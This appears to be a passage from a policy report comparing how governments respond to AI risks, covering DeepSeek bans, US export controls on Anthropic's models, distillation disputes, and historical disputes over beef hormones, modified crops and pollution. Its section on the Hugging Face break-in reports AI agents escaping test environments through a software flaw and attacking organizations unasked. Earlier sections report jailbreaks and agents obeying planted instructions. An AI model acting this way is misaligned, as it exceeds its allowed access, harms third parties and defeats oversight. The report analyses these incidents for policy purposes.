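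A crisis channel helps only if both sides use it. American and Soviet leaders set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the danger of slow messages, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The line between the United States and China has been less reliable. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, apparently because answering would have made the shootdown seem acceptable. Distrust can therefore keep states from using a channel even when its technical rules are clear.

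The two governments could test fairly easily how substantial their cooperation is. They could run a drill in which each sends the other a mock alert and reports how it would have responded, or publish a common definition of a serious incident, even a narrow one. A real alert about an embarrassing failure in the sender's own model would be a stronger sign, because a state that wanted only to appear cooperative would keep the failure quiet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce the staffing and thresholds that the channel still lacks.

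## National security measures and the disputes they cause

Governments give up more when they adopt security measures than when they sign declarations, so the measures are better evidence of what they fear. When several governments face the same AI system or incident, the danger is roughly the same for each, so differences in their responses must come from something else, such as perceived risk, industrial interests or existing laws.

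### Restrictions on Chinese models

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most popular apps in January 2025, and several governments restricted it within weeks.

| Government | Measure | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Blocked the app, January 2025 | Inadequate answers about personal data |
| Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using it, early 2025 | Data leaks to China, and censorship |
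| Australia | Ordered its removal from government devices, February 2025 | A foreign government could demand the data |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads, February to April 2025 | Transfers of personal data without consent |
| Czech Republic | Barred public bodies from using it, July 2025 | Chinese authorities could obtain the data |
| United States | Ordered civilian agencies to remove it, July 2026 | Servers in China, and Chinese access to data |

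Almost all of these grounds concern where the data goes, not what the model can do. A government can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The Czech cybersecurity agency made an exception for models run this way, and India's technology minister announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Britain left the choice to users. Singapore's national AI program adopted another Chinese open model, Alibaba's Qwen.

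Legal tradition explains Italy's measure against DeepSeek well. Italy's privacy regulator had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, so it was not singling out China. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended downloads of DeepSeek, then let them resume after the company changed its practices. Taiwan and Australia restricted only official use, which suggests they worried more about espionage than consumers' privacy. India, like Britain, had an economic reason to tolerate cheap models.

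Five of the six governments in the table had imposed their restrictions before CAISI, the American testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing.

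Anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards, so the 94% figure is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with the model. The finding about planted instructions is more troubling for ordinary users, because running the model on local servers does not fix the weakness. That weakness would be a reason to restrict Chinese models even where no data reaches China, but none of the six governments gave it as their main reason.

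The American order left out Kimi K3, although its hacking results would make it a more obvious target than DeepSeek's older models if policy were based on measured danger.

In its replies, China treats the restrictions as a matter of trade and politics. In February 2025, its foreign ministry said that Beijing never asks companies to collect data illegally, and accused other governments of stretching the idea of national security. In July 2026, after American officials had threatened sanctions, the commerce ministry called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, which is evidence that a ban would be expensive but not that the models are safe.

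### The June export-control order

Unlike the governments in the Chinese cases, which restricted a foreign product, the United States restricted an American one in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

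| Date | Action | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The public could use Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreigners | Nobody, because Anthropic shuts both models down |
| June 26 | Commerce permits limited use of Mythos 5 | Approved organizations, including their foreign staff |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic begins restoring access the next day |

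The US government and Anthropic described the danger differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that a narrow jailbreak had prompted the directive. It said it had watched a demonstration in which the technique found only a few minor flaws that were already known. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that, in Anthropic's tests, the technique was not unique to Fable 5.

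Both accounts could be accurate. A jailbreak that exposes minor flaws today might worry an official who expects a foreign intelligence service to improve it. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop every new model. The two sides mostly disagreed about how much risk to accept, and the demonstration could not settle that.

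Fear of misuse explains the order better than industrial interest does, because an American company lost its customers under the order. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals abroad. But fear of China and Russia does not explain why the order also covered British and Japanese users. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

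IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order covered all foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore applied equally to a bank in Paris and to Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* that Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too.

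It is doubtful that export controls suit these models. Customers use the models over the internet, and, as Tech Policy Press explains, the weights never leave the United States. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access and that the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which dates from a 2018 law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds a similar problem in the letter's wording, which targets the models themselves rather than particular outputs that might count as controlled technology.

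The order is also weak evidence of what the American government as a whole believed. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release days earlier. The administration was also already feuding with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A few officials could have issued the same order out of alarm or hostility to Anthropic.

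### How allies and China responded

European politicians reacted mainly to the loss of access. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. In later remarks on cybersecurity, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that models with strong hacking capabilities had to be safe and that Europeans had to be able to use them.

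Those demands make sense for a government that fears hacking as much as Washington does. According to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. A hospital or power company that loses such a tool is less safe if attackers can find the same flaws by other means. European officials who worried more about AI-assisted hacking therefore had more reason to object to the American precaution.

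The order confirmed an existing suspicion in China. Wang and Zhang, writing in the state newspaper China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, argued that the American government's growing control over AI companies closely resembles China's approach.

Limits on foreign access continued after Commerce lifted the order. In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding which organizations could use new models early, which companies had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration has not published its framework for advanced models, so it is unclear whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

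American security measures may already be affecting Britain. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give the UK AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that some British officials feared companies were falling in line with American protectionism. The article appeared in the Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in divisions between allies, and Anthropic could have declined for an ordinary reason such as lack of time. If the British officials were right, an American security measure has made it harder for an ally to assess the same danger.

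### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to escape their test environment and reach the internet. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both incidents resemble loss of control much more closely than the Fable jailbreak did, because nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets.

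The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31 (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On August 2, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked about outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

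*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal objection is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them, however serious they were.

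There are several replies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from development as well as use. The exemption is also harder to apply if the model was already on sale, and The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. Finally, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This argument is weaker, because that limit is meant for planned trials, not for an agent that escapes from a simulated one.

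The dispute is therefore about whether the duty to assess risk begins with development or with sale. If it begins with sale, the law has a large gap, since an agent can do damage before anyone buys it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap, because they don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

The US government's response has been less clear. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called on Congress to deal with the hacking incidents and described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the issues. The administration is not known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the models involved, although it had acted against Fable 5 within three days of that model's release because of what foreigners might do with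 it.

One explanation is that American officials rank foreign misuse above loss of control, and another is that they used the legal powers they had. An export control can block foreigners overnight, but it cannot contain an agent in an American data center. American law on computer crime depends largely on intent, which is difficult to establish when no human planned the break-in. Even the Commission, which had a law that names loss of control as a risk, took months to send its requests. If Congress gives the president the power to halt models at home, the government's response to the next escape will show which explanation is better.

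Industrial interest could also influence the European Commission, because both companies under scrutiny are American. In July, the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in return, according to The Next Web. American officials could easily see an AI investigation as another attack on their industry. But the Commission has followed a slow procedure, and its questions about containment are those a regulator worried about escapes would ask. It also sent its first requests to the developers of the most advanced models worldwide, not only to these two companies.

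### Rules on testing, weights and open release

Responses to incidents depend heavily on the rules a state already has. The next table compares the usual practice of four governments.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Up to 30 days of government access, formally voluntary | Security assessment before a public service opens | Developers must evaluate the most powerful models | Government tests models by agreement with companies |
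| Protection of weights | Mostly left to companies | Mostly left to companies, under general security and export laws | Required for the most powerful models | Voluntary code |
| Open weights | Encouraged | Encouraged, within content rules | Allowed, with lighter paperwork for less powerful models | No special limits |
| Military AI | Directive on human judgment and testing | Opposes a narrow class of weapons | Left to member states | Directive on human involvement and testing |

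The United States and China both check models before release, but for different things. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the American review focuses on advanced hacking skills and other national security concerns. The Chinese standard from TC260 calls for at least 2,000 test questions, largely about illegal or politically sensitive content. It also calls for a service to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. This difference fits what the two governments say they fear, but also legal tradition, since the Communist Party controlled publishing long before AI.

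Chinese and American government tests of AI models can contradict each other. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek counted how often its models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, and found that they did so four times as often as American models. Satisfying Beijing's test may therefore make a model do worse on Washington's. Engineering cannot resolve this conflict for a single model, and a joint test on political content would be pointless. Tests of hacking do not have this problem, because both governments want to know whether a model can break into a network.

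American practice has also changed too quickly for legal tradition to explain it. The president's order of June 2 explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. By the end of the month, Commerce had forced two models offline, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It dates the process to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which showed officials what such a model could do to computer networks. Greater fear of hacking best explains this change, and the system remains nominally voluntary because there is no licensing law.

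The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for evaluation. The "systemic risks" that concern the Commission include loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents (Fortune, 2026). Britain instead relies on voluntary cooperation from companies, which gave its institute early access to many models without a law, but companies can refuse without penalty. A plausible reason for Britain's choice is that the government wants AI companies to invest and so avoids burdening them.

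Rules for protecting model weights differ less between states than officials' frequent talk of theft would suggest. The Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped them that May. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them against theft, but its code of practice exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download. A strong Chinese open model can therefore lower the security that the EU expects of a weaker closed one. This is reasonable because an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

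Industrial interest explains much of how governments treat open-weight models. China promotes these models, which win it users abroad, and the American AI Action Plan of 2025 also encouraged them, partly to compete. The danger is the same whoever publishes the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A government worried mainly about misuse would therefore be more cautious about open models than closed ones. In June, however, the US government blocked a closed model that Anthropic could monitor and switch off.

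### Rules for military AI

Military rules are the weakest evidence of how much a state fears AI. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Britain's defense ministry issued its own directive on dependable AI in 2024. Neither country bans autonomous weapons outright, so both can say they take the danger seriously while remaining free to develop such weapons.

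In 2022, China told the United Nations that it considered some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but it defined them so narrowly that few armed forces would want a weapon that fit the definition. The weapon would have to be lethal, act without human involvement, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and change its behavior through learning. China publishes little about how it tests military AI. Military advantage explains this position better than a low estimate of the danger does, since a state could be very worried about accidents and still want to keep its weapons secret.

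The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act could not set rules for their armies even if every member government feared autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons shows that other states may not be able to tell from a country's formal rules how strictly it interprets them. American officials could defend blacklisting the company by saying that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how to fight. A foreign government would still have reason to doubt how strictly the United States interprets its own requirement for human judgment.

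### What the measures cost

Some costs of these measures are measurable, but mostly in days, not dollars.

| Cost | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access | Fable 5 was offline for 19 days; Anthropic said it served hundreds of millions of people | Losses to the company and its customers |
| Delayed release | GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its limited preview and government approval for a broad launch | The value of the delay to attackers and defenders |
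| Testing | Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards | How much of this work was duplicated |
| Compliance | Companies may need controls on every internal tool that uses a restricted model | Spending on lawyers, staff and software |
| Enforcement | 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 staff work on safety | The companies' cost of answering requests |

Future delays could be longer. The American review lasts up to 30 days, down from a proposed 90, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that a limited release to partners usually follows. A month's delay matters more in AI than in most industries, but defenders with early access can use the time to repair their systems.

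Compliance costs also fall on companies that don't develop AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that if their software automatically sent requests to a controlled model, they might have to keep foreign employees from using it. A company with staff in several countries could have to check nationality across its whole network. The law firm did not estimate what this would cost.

Fable 5 also shows how hard it is to count duplicated tests. The American government, the British institute, several private firms and Anthropic all tested its safeguards. Some of this repetition was useful, because one team may find a jailbreak that another missed. Tests that governments repeated only because they did not trust each other's results would be wasteful, but Anthropic's total does not count these separately. The EU is now building its own capacity to test models, which Virkkunen hopes will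 be working by 2027. This may add to the duplication, but Europe has reason to want its own capacity after losing access to Fable. The Next Web reports that the EU had also sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

Lost sales are another possible cost of the American restrictions. According to Chen and Li, Chinese language models had more weekly use than American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for 19 weeks in a row up to September 6. The June order cannot have started this lead, which dates back to late April, more than six weeks before the order. Low prices are a more likely cause. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, so the figure shows little about large customers who buy directly from American companies.

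Some of these problems would remain even if every government shared the same fears, because governments would still need to test models and would sometimes delay them. Differences in perceived risk most clearly add to these problems when one government's measure shuts out another that wanted the same protection, as happened to European institutions in June.

### Extraction and the charge of monopoly

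The longest-running dispute is about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. American officials accuse Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models, which the officials regard as theft and a way around security measures. China says that distillation is normal and that the United States wants a monopoly.

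Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in April of extraction on an industrial scale. The State Department then told American diplomats in a cable to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

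On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, said that extraction forms "the core" of the companies' strategy and is "not merely a supplement". It also said the practice strengthens China's military and hacking abilities. The next day, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking "a monopoly over computing power" and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

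Each side's evidence has weaknesses. Chen and Li wrote that the advisory contained no evidence, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that it listed which models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests. These details make the claim more credible, although outsiders would need the underlying records to check it. The details also don't show how much the Chinese models gained. Kratsios himself argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies get better at detecting extraction.

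One of the most specific accusations is also open to question. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used outputs from Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 was available to the public for about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, three in June and 15 in July. Moonshot could have used it to refine a nearly finished model in that time, but Fable 5 is unlikely to account for most of what Kimi K3 can do. China's commerce ministry similarly argued that some Chinese and American models had come out too close together for copying to explain them.

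China's charge of a double standard is partly fair. The ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. But DeepSeek's license for its R1 model expressly allows distillation, while American companies forbid rivals to train competing models on their outputs. Distilling a model with the developer's permission is different from opening thousands of fake accounts to do it without permission.

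For an American official who fears AI-assisted hacking, extraction undoes other precautions, because limiting access to Mythos achieves little if a rival can copy some of its skills into a model that anyone can download without its safeguards. In Beijing, the same limits look like an attempt to keep the best technology in American hands. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, which Breitbart reported on the day of the advisory, is unlikely to have changed that impression.

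American chip controls may encourage extraction, because distillation saves computing power and is therefore most attractive to companies that cannot buy enough chips. If Washington responds to extraction with tighter chip controls, Chinese companies will have more reason to extract. If American companies respond by checking their users' identities more strictly, honest Chinese customers will lose access too, which will seem to confirm the charge of monopoly.

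Stopping extraction serves both fear of misuse and industrial interest, so it is difficult to tell which matters more to Washington. An offer of supervised access would help distinguish the two motives. If American officials were worried only that stolen skills would lack safeguards, they might let Chinese companies use advanced models under monitoring. If they refused any arrangement that narrowed the gap, they would more likely be protecting the American lead. China could make its position more credible by punishing companies that use fake accounts, and it would lose nothing by doing so if the accusations are groundless.

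So far, the dispute has not prevented cooperation, since both governments announced the AI incident channel in the same month as the advisory.

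## Earlier disputes over food, pollution and nuclear weapons

Governments have disagreed over other dangers for decades. The outcomes of several of these disputes are known, though the cases only partly resemble AI. The United States and the European Union drew different conclusions from the same evidence about food, so their disagreements can be used to test whether differences in perceived risk lead to costs and disputes. Agreements on air pollution allow a comparison between the harm states fear and the cost of acting. American attempts to make other countries' nuclear weapons safer show when a worried state will help a rival.

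| | Beef and crops | Ozone and acid rain | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, laboratories can test meat and seeds | Mostly, by measuring the air | Hardly, because warheads are secret | Partly: they can test models but may miss secret training |
| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |
| Who owns the technology | Farmers and seed companies | Chemical and power companies | Governments | Mostly companies |
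| Does harm cross borders? | Mainly through imports | Yes | Yes | Depends on the danger |

### Hormones in beef

About two-thirds of American cattle receive growth hormones, which help them gain weight faster on less feed. The EU banned its own farmers from using them, and in January 1989 it began blocking meat from treated animals. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) traces the ban to a 1970s scandal, when farmers in France illegally gave a synthetic hormone to veal calves and Italian newspapers and consumers linked such meat to hormonal irregularities in adolescents. European consumers became even more suspicious of meat in the 1990s because of "mad cow disease", though it was unrelated to hormones.

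Both sides had access to the same science. A 1995 European Commission conference found no evidence of a health risk from natural hormones used to promote growth. Later EU reviews concluded that one of the six hormones in dispute, estradiol-17β, could cause cancer, and that the data were too limited to set a safe level for any of them. In 2007, another European review found convincing evidence that eating red meat was associated with some hormone-dependent cancers, but could not determine whether hormone residues contributed. American officials concluded that decades of use had revealed no harm, while European officials concluded that nobody had shown the meat to be safe.

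The EU and the United States disagreed mainly about who had to prove what, so further research did little to resolve their dispute. The EU commissioned 17 new studies after losing the first ruling. European officials said the results confirmed the danger, while American officials said the studies contained nothing new.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets each country decide how much risk to accept, but a country that restricts imports for safety reasons has to base the restriction on a risk assessment. In 1997, a WTO panel found that the EU had not done so. An appeal in 1998 upheld the main finding but left the EU free to carry out a proper assessment, and the EU missed the May 1999 deadline. The United States then asked permission to impose sanctions on $202 million of trade a year. According to the US trade representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, arbitrators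 allowed $116.8 million, their estimate of the yearly harm to American exports. Canada received permission for a further C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

The United States imposed a 100% duty on selected European foods, such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and chocolate. It spared Britain, whose agriculture minister had voted to end the ban. The duties provoked angry protests in France, according to the Bangkok Post's *EU seals deal to end US beef row*. American imports of the listed products fell from about $130 million a year in the late 1990s to under $15 million in 2008. This hurt the producers, but the duties covered less than 0.1% of transatlantic trade in goods, which exceeded $300 billion a year when the duties began.

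In 2008, WTO judges allowed the United States to keep its retaliatory duties and the EU to keep its ban on hormone-treated beef. Neither side had any prospect of a legal victory, so they made a deal in 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef raised without hormones, and the United States gradually dropped its duties. Exporters from Australia, Uruguay and Argentina then filled much of the quota, and in December 2016 the United States began steps to reinstate the duties. A second deal in 2019 reserved part of the quota for American beef. USTR valued that part at about $220 million a year at first, rising to $420 million over seven years.

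The two governments settled the dispute 30 years after the import ban took effect. Neither had changed its mind about the danger, but they had found a way to trade anyway. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, stressed that imported beef would still have to meet European standards. American ranchers who want to sell to Europe raise some cattle separately, sign statements that the animals have never received hormones, and have laboratories test tissue samples at slaughter.

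### Fear or protectionism?

American cattle producers have always called the ban protectionism, and they have some evidence. In the 1980s, Europe had large and expensive beef surpluses, and its farmers feared cheaper imports. But protectionism doesn't easily explain the 2009 deal, because hormone-free American beef competes with European beef just as treated beef would. A government that cared only about keeping foreign beef out would have had little reason to offer the quota, except to escape sanctions it had already tolerated for ten years. The 2019 deal is weaker evidence against protectionism, since it redivided an existing quota and left Australia and the South American exporters with a smaller share.

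Fear and commercial interest also reinforced each other. Many European producers opposed hormones because they did not want to give nervous shoppers another reason to stop buying meat. Public fear of AI has not put similar commercial pressure on companies so far. Most Americans who worry about AI cannot refuse it the way shoppers could refuse meat, because their employers, banks and search engine companies choose the models for them.

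### Modified crops

The dispute over genetically modified crops was more about the EU's approval process than about the crops themselves. According to a WTO (2006) summary, the EU applied a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. The case was unusual because the EU denied that the moratorium existed, so the United States, Canada and Argentina first had to prove that it did.

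The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural delay rather than a safety measure. Several EU members had also banned particular crops, and the panel found that none of those bans was based on a proper risk assessment. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel saw no sign that there was too little evidence to carry one out. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the United States did not want it to, and opposed involving Codex, the international food standards body, arguing that safety was not at issue.

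Even without that question, the case was slow. WTO panels normally have six months, but this one began work in March 2004 and published its findings in September 2006. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger 2006), written while the parties were still waiting, describes the repeated postponements. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester 2007) calls the result by far the longest panel report in the WTO's history.

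In early 2008, the United States asked for permission to impose sanctions. The EU objected, and the request went to arbitration (WTO (2008)) but never led to sanctions. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks on approvals. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the American complaint as pending, more than 23 years after it began.

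Commercial interests are harder to rule out as an explanation for the dispute over genetically modified crops than for the beef dispute. American farmers planted 55% of the world's modified crops in 2005, so the US government had good commercial reasons to call them safe. European farmers planted very few but depended on imported soy, much of it modified, to feed their animals. The EU kept importing that soy while several member states banned growing modified crops, which cost them less than banning the imports would have.

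### Which AI disputes resemble these

The food cases support the claim that unequal perceptions cause lasting friction, although they suggest that the friction can stay small. They are a reasonable guide to AI disputes about data and content. A government that worries about Chinese access to its citizens' data can ban an app without restricting other countries, much as the EU did when it turned away hormone-treated beef. A company can also offer a different version of its model in each market, just as ranchers raise different cattle for different markets. This works if the company runs the model on its own servers, but it can't keep the versions apart once it publishes the weights.

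The comparison is much weaker for dangers that do not arrive as imports. ABC News reported in *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026) that the EU suspended imports of Brazilian meat and other animal products on September 3, 2026, over the use of antibiotics in livestock. Santos (2026), in *EU Formally Bans Brazilian Meat From September Over Antimicrobial Rules*, puts the trade at about $1.8 billion a year, about 15 times the value of the American hormone sanctions, without adjusting for inflation. Heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which can reach Europe as easily in travelers as in meat. The ban therefore protects Europeans from only part of the danger, unless it persuades Brazilian farmers to use fewer antibiotics.

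Loss of control of an AI system would be even harder to stop at a border. A state that fears it has to influence how other countries develop AI, which is a far bigger demand than refusing a product. That fear could therefore probably cause more friction than the small sums in the beef dispute suggest.

Trade courts would also be too slow. The modified-crop panel took about two and a half years, whereas Washington imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 within three weeks. By the time a court ruled on an AI model, the developer would probably have long since replaced it. Governments can defend trade restrictions on national security grounds, and they are more likely to do so for AI than for food.

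### Fear and cost in air pollution

In 1994, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta published a theory meant to predict which states will support an environmental agreement. It sorts states by how badly the pollution would hurt them and how much it would cost them to cut it. They restate the theory and reply to critics in *National Self-interest* (2002).

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
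|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cutting pollution** | Bystander: little to gain, little to lose | Pusher: wants strict rules |
| **High cost of cutting pollution** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: worried, but unwilling to pay much |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the theory on two agreements. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its 21 signatories to cut sulfur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by 30% before the end of 1993.

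The theory predicted countries' positions on ozone well. On acid rain, it explained only the positions of the pushers. Most other countries did little about sulfur, whichever category the theory put them in. Every country that signed the Helsinki agreement met its target, but critics said the target was too low to help the environment much.

Some governments accepted stricter limits on ozone-destroying chemicals as replacements became cheaper. Countries whose companies hoped to sell cleaner technology favored tougher rules on both these chemicals and sulfur. An AI company that sold testing or monitoring tools might similarly encourage its government to support stricter rules.

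This explanation from interest still depends on perception, because officials can act on their state's vulnerability only if they know about it. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept this point and give the example of West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their forests were suffering. The pollution had been reaching those forests for years, but the government's estimate of the harm had changed. The two scholars suggest that China would similarly favor stronger climate action if it came to see its low-lying coast as more vulnerable to rising seas.

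Later tests on climate policy gave mixed results. Ian Rowlands calculated vulnerability and costs for 24 countries and used them to sort the countries into pushers, intermediates and draggers. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that 11 of the 24 behaved as predicted. Guessing at random among the three categories would get eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that vulnerability and costs predict how countries behave.

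Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts in five rich countries. Those in the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Japan expressed concern about the ecological effects of climate change, while those in the United States, the only laggard of the five, stressed the cost of cutting emissions. This pattern fits the theory, but such interviews have a weakness, since people tend to describe their country's existing policy as a response to its situation. Kawashima also found that in three of the countries, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost.

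The theory applies at least roughly to AI. The United States and China have the leading AI industries, so they would lose the most from restraint. The theory predicts that they will be draggers if they see little danger and intermediates if they are worried. It predicts that the EU, which would lose less, will favor stricter rules, and the EU's binding rules are the strictest of the three. However, the theory cannot explain why the United States turned against AI declarations in 2025, because neither its exposure to AI nor the cost of restraint had changed enough. Kawashima's finding about leaders is a better guide to that episode.

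### Paying for the ozone layer

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used little of the restricted chemicals per person, but they expected to build many refrigerators and did not see why they should pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. The protocol allowed developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Both governments still declined to join and asked for money.

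In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays only the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different coolant. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion.

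The United States at first opposed the fund because it did not want to set a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition when the text made clear that the fund was not a precedent.

The money probably influenced China and India, since both had made it a condition of joining. Trade restrictions also pushed them to join, so the payments don't fully explain their decision. The fund removed most of the cost of joining, so neither country had to become more afraid of ultraviolet light first.

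Sprinz and Vaahtoranta conclude from cases like this that a transfer works best if it is small compared with the donor's wealth and large compared with the recipient's. The ozone payments easily met that condition in the early 1990s, but a US payment to China for restraint in AI would not, because China's economy is now far too large for a few hundred million dollars to matter.

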